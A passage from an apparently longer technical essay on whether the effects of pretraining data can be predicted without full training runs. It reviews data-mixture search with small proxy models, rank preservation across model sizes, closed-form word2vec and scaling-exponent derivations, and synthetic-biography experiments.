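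Even two general benchmarks can give different results when used to compare datasets. One of Li and colleagues' deduplication settings removed repeated passages as short as five words, while another removed only those of at least 13 words. Models trained on the two versions scored 44.5 and 45.3 on the 22 tasks, but 32.5% and 44.3% on MMLU. The researchers had also split the data into a different number of parts for each version, so passage length may not explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues point out that the five-word setting would delete lines like "1 stick of butter" from recipes, and that the answers to multiple-choice questions are often short too. Someone reading a few damaged pages could have noticed this, but only if they had thought to check short lines.

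FineWeb's last heuristic filters show how measurement can replace some of the trials. Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics for two versions of the 2013 snapshot, one deduplicated on its own and the other against all newer snapshots. They looked for values that were more common in the worse version, which had, for instance, many more pages where fewer than 12% of lines ended with punctuation. This gave 16 candidate rules, which they tested by training models. Together, the three rules they chose removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

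All 16 rules gave scores between 42.0% and 42.9%, so the researchers were using training runs to choose among options that differed little. They had already narrowed down the possible rules, mostly by comparing the statistics. But they knew which version of the snapshot was worse because they had trained models on its text.

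## Can the best mixture of training data be predicted from small runs?

After filtering each source, a developer must decide how much of the training data should come from web pages, code, books, scientific papers and other sources. These proportions are the data mixture. Even for code alone, the trials had conflicting results about the best share, and most training sets have many sources. Testing many mixtures at full size would cost far more than training the final model, so researchers try to predict the best mixture from much smaller runs.

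### The space of mixtures

With *K* sources, a mixture is a list of nonnegative shares *r*₁, …, *r*_K that add up to one. The set of all such lists is a simplex. For two sources, such as web text and code, it is a line segment from all web text to all code, and for three it is a triangle. Raising one share means lowering another, so the effect of adding code depends on what the code replaces.

The number of possible mixtures grows quickly with the number of sources. Many of the experiments use 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of text. Even if each source's share must be a multiple of ten percent, 17 sources allow more than five million mixtures.

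Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe the choice as one search inside another. The inner search is training, which finds weights θ(*r*) that suit the mixture *r*. The outer search looks for the mixture that minimizes

*L*_val(θ(*r*)),

the trained model's loss on held-back text. Checking one mixture exactly takes a whole training run, so practical methods replace part of the search with something cheaper.

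### A formula for the loss

In *Data Mixing Laws* (2025), Ye and colleagues proposed predicting the loss with a formula:

*L*_i(*r*) = *c*_i + *k*_i exp(Σ_j *t*_ij *r*_j).

Here *L*_i is the loss on held-back text of kind *i*, and *r*_j is the share of source *j* in the training data. The constant *c*_i is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and *k*_i scales the part of the loss above that floor. Each *t*_ij measures how strongly source *j* affects the loss on text of kind *i*. The more negative *t*_ij is, the more source *j* lowers that loss.

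The shares add up to one, so adding ln *k*_i to every *t*_ij has the same effect as multiplying by *k*_i. The formula therefore doesn't need *k*_i, and *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) omits it. That leaves *K* + 1 numbers to estimate for each kind of text, which is 18 for each kind with the Pile's 17 sources.

For an example with invented numbers, suppose a model trains on web text and code, and

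*L*_web = 2.0 + 1.5 exp(−1.2 *r*_web − 0.2 *r*_code)

*L*_code = 0.8 + 1.8 exp(−0.3 *r*_web − 2.5 *r*_code).

| Share of code | Loss on web text | Loss on code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.45 | 2.13 | 2.29 |
| 25% | 2.58 | 1.57 | 2.07 |
| 50% | 2.74 | 1.24 | 1.99 |
| 100% | 3.23 | 0.95 | 2.09 |

Code follows a simple pattern. Each extra 50 percentage points of code cuts the part of the loss above 0.8 to a third, from 1.33 to 0.44 to 0.15. A developer who had trained models only with 0%, 50% and 100% code could work out the floor from those three results and predict the loss of 1.57 at 25% without a fourth run. (Real losses vary a little by chance, so she would want more than three.)

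The best mixture depends on how much web text and code each matter. If they matter equally, the average loss is lowest at about 58% code. If web text matters three times as much as code, the best share of code is about 24%.

She could guess that training on code lowers the loss on code, but she can't get the size of *t*_ij from the formula, so she has to estimate it from training runs.

### Hundreds of tiny models

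RegMix (Liu et al., 2025) estimates the effect of the mixture without assuming a particular formula. Mao and Du (2026) reanalyze its main experiment in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*.

1. Draw 512 random mixtures of the Pile's 17 sources.
2. Train a proxy model on a billion tokens of each mixture. Each proxy model has one million weights, not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers.
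3. Record each proxy's loss on held-back text.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the 17 shares. RegMix uses LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees.
5. Use the regression to predict the loss for a large number of new mixtures, which takes almost no computation, and average the few with the lowest predictions.
6. Train the large model on the resulting mixture.

Mao and Du tested such a regression on mixtures that were not used to fit it. It correctly predicted which of two mixtures would have the lower loss 96% of the time for other models of the same size. For models a thousand times larger, with a billion weights, it was right 93% of the time, though this test had only 64 mixtures. An even simpler regression, which summarizes the proxies' results as one number per source and adds those numbers in proportion to the sources' shares, was right for 86% of pairs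 at the larger size.

### Getting more from each small run

One way to improve on RegMix is to choose the small runs' mixtures more carefully. Mao and Du treat the runs as a designed experiment, like those used to develop food recipes. They model the loss as

Σ_j *b*_j *r*_j + Σ_j<k *b*_jk *r*_j *r*_k,

with one number for each source and one for each pair. The strongest pair in the RegMix data was web text and arXiv papers, with *b*_jk = −2.62. By the formula, an equal mixture of the two has a loss about 0.66 below the average of the losses for each one alone. Mao and Du take this to mean that the sources complement each other, but diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. In the invented example, the loss on code at equal shares is 1.24, well below the midpoint of 1.54 between the two extremes, because the first half of the code helps more than the second.

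The most informative mixtures for fitting this formula are mostly extreme ones, with a single source or two sources in equal parts. In a simulation, fitting the formula to such mixtures ranked new mixtures as well as fitting it to RegMix's random ones, and needed about a quarter fewer runs. However, Mao and Du generated the simulated losses from their own fitted formula plus random noise, so the result depends on the formula being right, even for extreme mixtures unlike most of those in the RegMix data.

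Baniecki and colleagues tested a similar idea by training models. Their method, LinMix, first caps each source's share so that the large model won't have to repeat any text. For each small run, they add sources in random order, each up to its cap, until the training data is complete. Nearly every source is then either at its cap or absent, which makes the sources' effects easier to separate. They use linear regression to estimate each source's contribution, then build the final mixture from the sources with the highest estimates, each at its cap.

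With web text divided into 24 topics, LinMix and random mixtures both gave good predictions for new small runs. With 288 finer groups, the caps forced the random mixtures to stay close to the natural proportions, so the results varied too little for any regression to learn much from them. Even with 1,024 runs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was at most 0.39. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) LinMix gave better predictions with half as many runs.

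Of the 24 topics, LinMix found that health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content contributed most to performance on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Someone who associated common sense with everyday life might have guessed the first three, but probably not adult content.

Another approach is to record more from each run. RegMix uses only the final loss, but *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also uses losses from earlier in training. Its regression predicts the loss at the next checkpoint from the current step, mixture and loss. The method uses these predictions to choose a new mixture at five points during the large model's training. With 128 proxy models, the large model averaged 47.9% to 48.2% on 13 tasks, compared with 47.4% for RegMix with 512. The gain is small, but all 26 settings tried did better than RegMix.

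Researchers can also test a mixture without training a model on it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Decouple Searching from Training* with a method called DeMix. They train seven copies of one base model, each on one of seven datasets combined with an equal amount of general text. To imitate a model trained on 20% of the first dataset and 80% of the second, they average the two copies' weights in those proportions. This works approximately, because each copy's weights move only about 10% from the shared starting point, and changes that small roughly add up.

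The merged models were checked against 96 real models, each trained on 50 billion tokens of a different mixture. The merged models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with those of the real models. Conventional proxies reached 0.82, but training all 112 of them took 1,344 billion tokens, compared with about 210 billion for the seven copies.

### Does the ranking hold at a larger size?

All these methods assume rank preservation, meaning that if one mixture is better than another for the small models, it is also better for the large one. The losses can differ greatly between sizes without affecting which mixture is chosen.

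In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often results from small models correctly predict which of two corpora is better. They trained models on each of 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion weights, with 100 tokens of text per weight. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models, but stopped most of the repeat runs early. They compared all 300 pairs of corpora by average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

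Magnusson and colleagues compared models with 150 million weights to predict which of two corpora would be better for a model with a billion weights. They were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extrapolating it. In principle, extrapolation can detect that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, but none of the eight methods gave better decisions than the single-size comparison for the same amount of computation.

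Prediction accuracy varied widely by benchmark. The easier set of ARC science questions was predictable with about 100,000 times less computation than the large run used. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions beat guessing only when they came from partly trained copies of the large models. A benchmark is easier to predict if the corpora produce very different scores, or if repeated runs on the same corpus produce similar ones. At the largest size, scores for some corpora had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points between runs, so some of the wrong predictions may have been about pairs of corpora that were nearly tied.

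The accuracy of the predictions also depended on how the researchers scored the small models. When they recorded the probability a small model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, they could predict which corpus was better more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the large run's computation. Schaeffer and colleagues had similarly argued that the choice of score affects whether abilities seem to appear suddenly.

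DataDecide is a better test of choosing between corpora than of adjusting the proportions in a mixture. Only three of its 25 corpora are blends of two others in different proportions, while most differ in their sources or filters. The RegMix test probably had higher accuracy because its mixtures varied widely and it compared losses, which are less noisy than benchmark scores.

### Why small runs mislead

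Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point to a flaw in the usual procedure, which DataDecide also uses, in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* Researchers train the small models with the same settings on every dataset to keep comparisons fair. But the best settings depend on the data, and developers adjust them to the chosen dataset before training a large model. The dataset that does best in small runs may therefore not be the best one after the settings are adjusted.

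The most important setting is the learning rate, η, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. After one step, the loss on held-back text changes by approximately

−η (*g*_val · *g*) + (η²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*,

where *g* and *g*_val are the gradients on the training text and the held-back text, and *H* describes how the held-back loss curves. The first term measures how far the training text moves the weights in a useful direction. The second, when positive, is the penalty for overshooting.

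This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the loss changes by −3η + 2η² for dataset A and −2η + 0.5η² for dataset B (again with invented numbers). At η = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.28 and B by 0.195, so A looks better. At η = 1, A lowers it by 1 and B by 1.5, so B looks better.

Wang and colleagues observed a reversal like this when they compared DCLM-Baseline with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At one learning rate, a model with 125 million weights did better when trained on the original, but at a slightly higher rate it did better when trained on the stricter version.

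They recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The first term then dominates, and the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the held-back text for the network. They tested this on 23 datasets, many of which differed only in the proportions of their sources, and tuned the large models' settings separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 with very low ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of pairs in the right order rises from under 78% to more than 88%.

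Wang and colleagues also proved that the method preserves rankings in sufficiently wide random-feature models, a much simplified kind of network. For real language models, the evidence covers only those with up to a billion weights, trained on each text once.

### Mathematics and code

Li and colleagues compared proxies trained on 2 billion tokens each with reference models trained on 50 billion. The rank correlation was 0.85 for mathematics, 0.60 for code and only 0.12 for general tasks. General scores were hard to rank partly because they barely changed with the mixture. These results only partly support the paper's argument that very small proxies are especially unreliable for mathematics and code because such models are too weak at these tasks.

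Among the best quarter of mixtures, though, the correlation for mathematics was −0.20. The proxies could be used to identify poor mixtures for mathematics, but not to pick the best of the good ones. With 12 billion tokens per proxy, this correlation rose to 0.97. These figures are imprecise because each comes from only 24 mixtures.

In DataDecide, small models also predicted the large models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks little better than guessing, even when the researchers used the probability of the correct answer as the score. Switching to that score made two code benchmarks about 80% predictable.

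The size of the proxies may not be the only cause. Baniecki and colleagues used proxies with 100 million weights to choose mixtures for GSM8K, the set of simple word problems. The large model solved 13.5% of the problems when trained on RegMix's choice, 21.4% when trained on natural proportions, and 33.7% when trained on LinMix's choice. RegMix and LinMix used the same number and size of proxies, so the difference between their results came from which mixtures the researchers tested and how they used the results.

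### Mixtures chosen without training runs

The simplest alternatives set the proportions by a rule. Chen and colleagues list equal shares for all sources and natural proportions, where each source's share matches its size. Temperature sampling is a compromise between these two. If *p*_i is a source's natural share, its new share is proportional to

*p*_i^(1/*T*).

At *T* = 1 each source keeps its natural share, and as *T* grows the shares approach equality. Two sources with natural shares of 90% and 10% get 75% and 25% at *T* = 2. Developers of multilingual models have often used values of *T* between 1.43 and 3.33 to give more weight to languages with little text. Another rule, UniMax, makes the shares as equal as possible without repeating any source more than a set number of times.

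These rules need only the size of each source, which is one of the easiest statistics to collect. A newer method, MEDU, needs no new training runs, but it relies on an existing language model to estimate how useful each source would be. Direct comparisons mostly favor methods that use training runs, though Chen and colleagues consider simple rules reasonably competitive.

| Comparison | Rule or human choice | RegMix | Newer method |
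|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, 24 topics | 43.7% (natural proportions) | 49.6% | 51.0% (LinMix) |
| HellaSwag, 288 groups | 54.1% (natural proportions) | 54.7% | 61.5% (LinMix) |
| GSM8K, 40 sources | 21.4% (natural proportions) | 13.5% | 33.7% (LinMix) |
| Average of 13 tasks, 17 sources | 44.8% (chosen by people) | 47.4% | 48.4% (RegMix-D) |
| Average rank, 7 datasets (lower is better) | 36.7 (equal shares) | 28.0 | 24.0 (DeMix) |

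The developers of each newer method ran the comparison themselves, and LinMix's results come from a single large run per mixture. LinMix also used each benchmark's practice questions to choose a separate mixture for that benchmark, while natural proportions aren't tuned to any particular test. Still, the comparisons suggest that a source's size is a poor guide to its value. They don't test whether richer statistics of the text could be a better guide.

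### How much cheaper the experiments become

By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the searches use between about half a percent of the compute of one large training run and four times as much.

| Search | Small runs | Cost compared with one run of the large model tested |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix-D | 128 models with 1 million weights | 0.5% |
| RegMix | 512 models with 1 million weights | 2% |
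| LinMix, 24 topics | 512 models with 30 million weights | 48% |
| DataDecide, one model per corpus | 25 models with 150 million weights | 56% |
| LinMix, 288 groups | 1,024 models with 60 million weights | 380% |
| DeMix | 7 models with 1.7 billion weights | 420% |

The first two figures leave out the embeddings, which can outnumber the other weights in such small models, so the true costs are higher.

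These methods take far less compute than testing every option at full size. Comparing 25 corpora with DataDecide's models of 150 million weights takes about 1/44 of the compute needed to train 25 large models, but it picks the wrong corpus in about one pair in five. DeMix tests 112 mixtures with about 1/26 of the compute needed to train a model on each.

A search that takes four times as much computation as the final run makes sense only if developers can use its result for a larger model. LinMix's most compute-intensive search would take less than 0.01% of the computation needed to train a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. But none of these experiments tested a ranking at close to that size. In the largest test, from DeMix, mixtures chosen with models of 1.7 billion weights also did well at 8 billion.

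The disputed fourth premise holds only where no method takes much less computation than the training run. Small runs can usually identify the better mixture with far less. But all the successful searches start by training models on the data, so the evidence supports the claim that experiments can use tens of times less computation, and sometimes a much smaller fraction, but not that deduction can replace them.

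## Can learning be calculated from measured statistics of the data?

To replace training runs with deduction, researchers would have to use statistics counted in the text to calculate what a network will learn. They can now do almost all of this for one simple kind of network.

### Word vectors from a table of counts

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a small network that represents each word as a vector, meaning a list of a few hundred numbers. Training makes the vectors of two words more alike if the words often appear near each other in text, and less alike if they don't. The vectors can also complete analogies, although the network isn't trained to do this. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is often "queen".

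Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, calculated such vectors directly from counts. Let *P*_ij be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear within a short distance of each other, and *P*_i the share of the text that word *i* makes up. Each pair of words then gets the score

*M*_ij = (*P*_ij − *P*_i *P*_j) / [½ (*P*_ij + *P*_i *P*_j)].

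Two words score 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they appear together three times as often as chance, and −2 if they never appear together. For a slightly simplified version of word2vec, the researchers showed that training ends with the vectors whose products best reproduce this table of scores. Standard linear algebra finds the same vectors without training.

The test used two billion tokens of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. Ordinary word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 66.3% for the calculated vectors. Building the table and calculating the vectors took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, which is often faster than training word2vec.

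The counts also determine the order in which the simplified network learns. Linear algebra splits the table into independent patterns, each with a strength λ. If training starts from very small vectors of size *s*, the network learns a pattern after a time of about

(1/λ) ln(λ/*s*²),

so it learns strong patterns first. On Wikipedia, the three strongest correspond roughly to biography, government and geography.

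For this network, the disputed fourth premise is false, because researchers can find out what it learns without training it. But they needed more than the counts. Levy and Goldberg had already shown in 2014 that, if the vectors can contain as many numbers as necessary, word2vec's loss is lowest when the products of the vectors equal ln(*P*_ij / *P*_i *P*_j). With only 200 numbers per word, vectors calculated from the table of logarithms complete just 8.4% of the analogies. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for pairs that almost never occur together, so those pairs dominate the fit. Setting the negative entries to zero raises the score to 50.6%. All these tables come from the same counts, so someone with perfect counts and a correct theorem could still have predicted the trained vectors badly.

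### Why the months form a circle

Inside large language models, researchers have found that the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this shape from word counts. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August. If every entry in a table depends only on the distance around a loop, the table's patterns are always sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year. This gives each month the coordinates

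(cos θ, sin θ),

where θ is its position in the year as an angle, and these points form a circle. Faster waves add small ripples. To predict the size of every ripple, the researchers need just one number from the data, which describes how quickly co-occurrence fades as the interval grows.

The proof covers word-vector models such as word2vec. The predicted shapes also closely match the vectors inside large language models, but the proof does not cover those models.

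The circle mostly survives when every sentence that mentions two months is deleted. Karkada and colleagues explain that many other words also vary with the time of year, so how often a month appears with those words still reflects its place in the calendar. A researcher who counted only how often months appear together would have wrongly predicted that the deletion would destroy the circle. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar result for analogies, which persist after researchers remove the word pairs involved, such as "king" and "queen", from the corpus.

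*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same approach to categories. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific, and finds that average co-occurrence falls with the distance between two words in the tree.

### From correlations to a scaling exponent

For language models themselves, scaling exponents would be among the most useful quantities to derive. Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could reliably predict these exponents across realistic settings. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer a formula for one of them, which describes how fast the loss falls as the amount of text grows. The formula applies when the model is large enough and trains for long enough that only more text would help.

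Their central idea is that a model with little data can learn to use only the most recent tokens, and that more data lets it use tokens further back. To find out how far back, they first measure how strongly tokens *n* positions apart depend on each other. For every pair of tokens, they count how much more or less often the pair occurs at that distance than chance would produce. They then take the strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table. It falls roughly as

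*n*^(−β).

The researchers estimate these correlations from a finite sample, and so does the model. In a dataset of *P* tokens, chance makes each entry in the table vary by an amount proportional to *P*^(−1/2). The model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than this noise. Setting *n*^(−β) equal to *P*^(−1/2), apart from constants, gives the longest usable context:

*n** ∝ *P*^(1/(2β)).

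The next step is to work out how much a longer context helps. Let *H*_n be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach if it saw only the last *n* tokens. (The limit *H* for predicting letters from the one before, in Karpathy's list of names, is *H*₁.) As *n* grows, *H*_n falls toward a floor, *H*_∞, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as

*n*^(−γ).

If the model makes nearly the best possible use of the context within its reach, its loss is close to *H*_n at *n* = *n**. Substituting the formula for *n** gives

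loss − *H*_∞ ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

The scaling exponent is therefore γ/(2β), which is larger when context helps more quickly (larger γ) and smaller when correlations fade faster (larger β).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both numbers for two datasets. TinyStories consists of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, how fast correlations fade | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
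| γ, how fast context helps | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent fitted to eight dataset sizes (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Data needed to halve the loss above the floor | 42 times as much | 136 times as much |

The last row follows from the predicted exponent. On TinyStories, halving the gap takes 2^(1/0.185), or about 42, times as much data. The model has to use about 8.4 times as many tokens of context, because 8.4^0.325 is about 2, and correlations at that distance stand out from the noise only with 8.4^1.76 times as much data, which is again about 42. On WikiText, the factor is 2^(1/0.141), or about 136, and halving the gap a second time would take another factor of 136.

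Small errors in the exponent change the factor a lot. Within the stated uncertainty, the factor for WikiText could be from about 65 to 390. For TinyStories the range is only 33 to 56, but language models wrote those stories, so WikiText is the only test on natural data.

### How well the formula fits trained models

The researchers trained a separate transformer on each amount of text, mostly with the GPT-2 design and about 98 million weights. They tuned the settings each time and checked whether a larger model would do better. The fitted exponents in the table agree with the predictions on both datasets, but on TinyStories the agreement weakens when the fit includes larger amounts of text. Fitting the first five dataset sizes gives an exponent of 0.177 to 0.195, while fitting the first 12 gives 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps with the prediction.

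They also tested the theory on the loss for tokens that the model predicts from exactly *n* earlier ones. As the dataset grows, this loss follows a very different curve for each *n*. According to the theory, the curves should coincide if the loss is multiplied by *n*^γ and the amount of data is divided by *n*^(2β). With the measured exponents, the curves for the GPT-2 models did coincide, and the match was visibly worse with a β outside its error range. This is better evidence than a single matching exponent because many curves had to agree.

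A model with the LLaMA design was an exception. On TinyStories, its curves matched best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. That value would imply a scaling exponent of 0.25, but the model's loss fell at a rate compatible with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### What still came from trained models

Anyone can measure β by counting pairs of tokens. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens has about 67 million possible pairs, which a computer can tabulate for each distance. The entropies *H*_n are much harder to measure by counting. There are so many possible long sequences that almost every long context in a corpus occurs only once, as with long strings of letters in Karpathy's names.

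Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated γ from trained models. A model's average loss with *n* tokens of context can't be lower than *H*_n, and it approaches *H*_n as the training data grows. They measured how the loss of the model trained on the most data fell as the context got longer. On TinyStories they used contexts of one to 16 tokens. On WikiText, only the losses at the first three context lengths had clearly settled, so the central estimate of γ comes from three points.

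The main weakness of the result as an example of deduction from data is that it requires training a model. To predict how the loss will fall on a new corpus, a researcher has to measure β by counting, then train a model on a large part of the corpus to get γ. Since γ comes from the largest run, she can skip only the smaller ones. The method would be more useful for forecasting the results of training on even more text.

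The prediction isn't circular, though, because the two measurements could have disagreed with the formula. γ describes how one model's loss changes with context length, while the scaling exponent describes how loss changes between models trained on different amounts of text.

There may also be ways to get γ without training a network. The researchers found consistent entropy curves for several designs, including infini-gram, a language model that looks up how often sequences occur in a corpus. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski estimated the exponent in 2016 by compressing text, and got about 0.23. They used mostly news articles and counted characters instead of tokens, so their figure need not match WikiText's exactly. But forecasting requires more than a rough estimate, because using 0.23 instead of 0.265 would raise the predicted increase in data needed to halve the gap on WikiText from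 136 times to about 290 times.

Whether the formula holds also depends on the network, because the formula assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well. Suppose the error from using that context badly falls as *P*^(−δ). The scaling exponent is then the smaller of δ and γ/(2β), so the statistics of the language determine it only if δ is at least γ/(2β). The researchers checked a GPT-2 model on TinyStories and found that this condition held for context lengths up to 12. They expect it to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features. On some artificial data, convolutional networks have done better than the formula allows. A researcher therefore can't tell from the two statistics alone whether a new design will follow the formula.

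The experiments also reach only a few tens of tokens back, while current models can take in more than 100,000. On WikiText, correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens apart and at another rate beyond that. The researchers used the first rate because their datasets were too small for the second to matter. By their formula, a dataset 10,000 times as large would make the usable context about 130 times as long, far beyond the distance where a β of 0.94 applies. Someone could measure the correlations at those distances, but nobody has shown that γ stays the same there.

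### Power laws without power laws in the data

The idea of getting scaling exponents from the structure of data is older than this formula. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a model in which random, fixed weights turn each input into a set of features, and only the last layer learns. They began by splitting the variation in a dataset into independent patterns and ranking them by size. In both a collection of small photographs and a set of Wikipedia articles, the size of the *i*th pattern fell roughly as

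*i*^(−(1+α)).

In their model, the loss then falls as a power of the amount of data or the number of features, whichever is smaller, with exponent α. They summarized this as "power-law in, power-law out". Data without structure produced no such scaling, and the loss stopped improving where the power law in the data ended. If language models worked the same way, a researcher could calculate the exponent directly from the data. But language models learn their features during training, while the random features in this model stay fixed.

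Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that the loss can follow a power law even when the data has none. They generated sequences by random walks on a network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 random connections. Each point was a token, and the next token was a random neighbor of the current one. In these sequences, all tokens appear about equally often, and correlations between tokens fade exponentially with their distance in the sequence, which is faster than any power law. The loss of small transformers trained on these walks still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75.

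That exponent would also have been hard to deduce, even with complete knowledge of the source. The obvious way to learn a random walk is to count how often each point follows every other point. Barkeshli and colleagues calculated that the excess loss of a program that does this falls in proportion to 1/*P*, an exponent of 1. The transformers' excess loss fell more slowly, and the statistics of the walk alone don't explain why.

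These results don't contradict the formula γ/(2β). In a random walk, only the current token helps to predict the next, so the model gains nothing from learning to use longer contexts. All the improvement has to come from predicting better from the current token, which is the part of learning that δ describes. But the results do mean that a power-law loss curve is no evidence for the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. The evidence for it is that the measured exponents match the predicted ones and that the rescaled curves coincide.

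A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on real web text and on simplified versions of it. The simplest version came from a table of how often each token follows each other token, so it had no structure beyond adjacent pairs. Small transformers generated the intermediate versions. The data exponent was 0.55 for the simplest text, about 0.46 for the intermediate versions, and 0.51 for real web text. If longer contexts determined the exponent for real text, we would expect a larger difference between real text and the simplest text, where longer contexts don't help prediction.

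An exponent of 0.51 also implies that halving the loss above the floor takes about four times the data, compared with 136 times for WikiText. The datasets and models differed, but much of the gap may come from whether the researchers included a floor in their fits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.5 to 3.25 each time the data quadruples. With a floor of 3, the loss above the floor halves each time, and the exponent is 0.5. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of loss and data size, with no floor, gives an exponent of about 0.07. Barkeshli and colleagues included a floor, and warn that leaving it out can reduce exponents by more than half. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines without one, both for γ and for the exponents of their trained models.

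Their prediction can still match their models when the floor is left out. If the loss at each dataset size equals *H*_n at the longest usable context, the omission lowers γ and the fitted exponent by the same factor, so the formula still holds over the range they measured. But the factors of 42 and 136 then describe how fast the loss itself was falling in that range, and would be poor guides to how much data it takes to get closer to the true floor.

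### From the loss to what a model can do

Even an exact exponent gives only the rate at which the loss falls. Forecasting the loss itself also requires its floor and the constant that multiplies the power of *P*, and the theory provides neither. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that designs with the same exponent may have quite different constants. A developer therefore can't use β and γ alone to predict which of two datasets will give the lower loss at a given size.

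The two exponents also can't show which facts a model will learn. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are each a single token, and someone swapped them in every Wikipedia article. The strength of the correlations at every distance and the entropies would stay the same, so both exponents would too. But a model trained on the altered text would give Rome as the capital of France.

An ability can also be needed too rarely to noticeably affect the average loss. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002. Nobody would notice this in a loss curve, even though the model would now get most sums right.

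The full table of word-pair counts contains much more information than two exponents. It records which words appear near "Paris", and researchers can use it to calculate one real ability, the analogy score of the simplified word2vec, because word2vec learns only from pair counts. A transformer also learns from word order and from combinations of many tokens, which are too numerous to tabulate. Nobody has yet derived from counts whether a transformer trained on natural text will do arithmetic or learn in context.

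Some abilities may build on structures that researchers can derive. The circle of months could help a language model work out which month comes five months after November, since moving five months ahead is a fixed rotation around the circle. The word counts predict the circle, but researchers still have to test a trained model to see whether it can do the calculation.

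## Do findings from artificial tasks hold for models trained on natural text?

Researchers often train small networks on artificial data when nobody can calculate what a transformer will learn. They know the rule that generates the data, can change one property while keeping the rest fixed, and can train many models because each one is small. If the findings held for natural text, researchers could learn a lot about language models without using any natural data.

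### A hundred thousand invented people

A model trained on web text can correctly answer where Abraham Lincoln was born. It may have extracted the answer from a biography, or its training text may have included the same question with its answer. In a paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people to separate these two explanations.

A program gave each person a unique name and a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determined the city where the person worked. The program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers pretrained a transformer with 124 million weights on these biographies alone, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked it about the other half. Apart from lucky guesses, the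 model could answer these questions only by using what it had learned from the biographies.

| Biographies in the pretraining data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

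With one biography per person, the model reproduced the biographies almost perfectly but could not answer most questions about them. A model with 682 million weights, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed. To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal representations. With one biography per person, the classifiers predicted the employer only about 2% of the time until the model had processed the word just before it. The model had apparently learned that a certain birth date and university lead to a certain employer, without linking the employer to the name. With five shuffled wordings per person, the classifiers could predict nearly all six facts from the name alone.

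Natural text describes famous people in many different wordings and most other people in few. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people in their training data, the model also became much better at answering questions about the rest. An experiment that varied no one's biography would have made models look worse at answering these questions than they are when trained on data with such uneven coverage.

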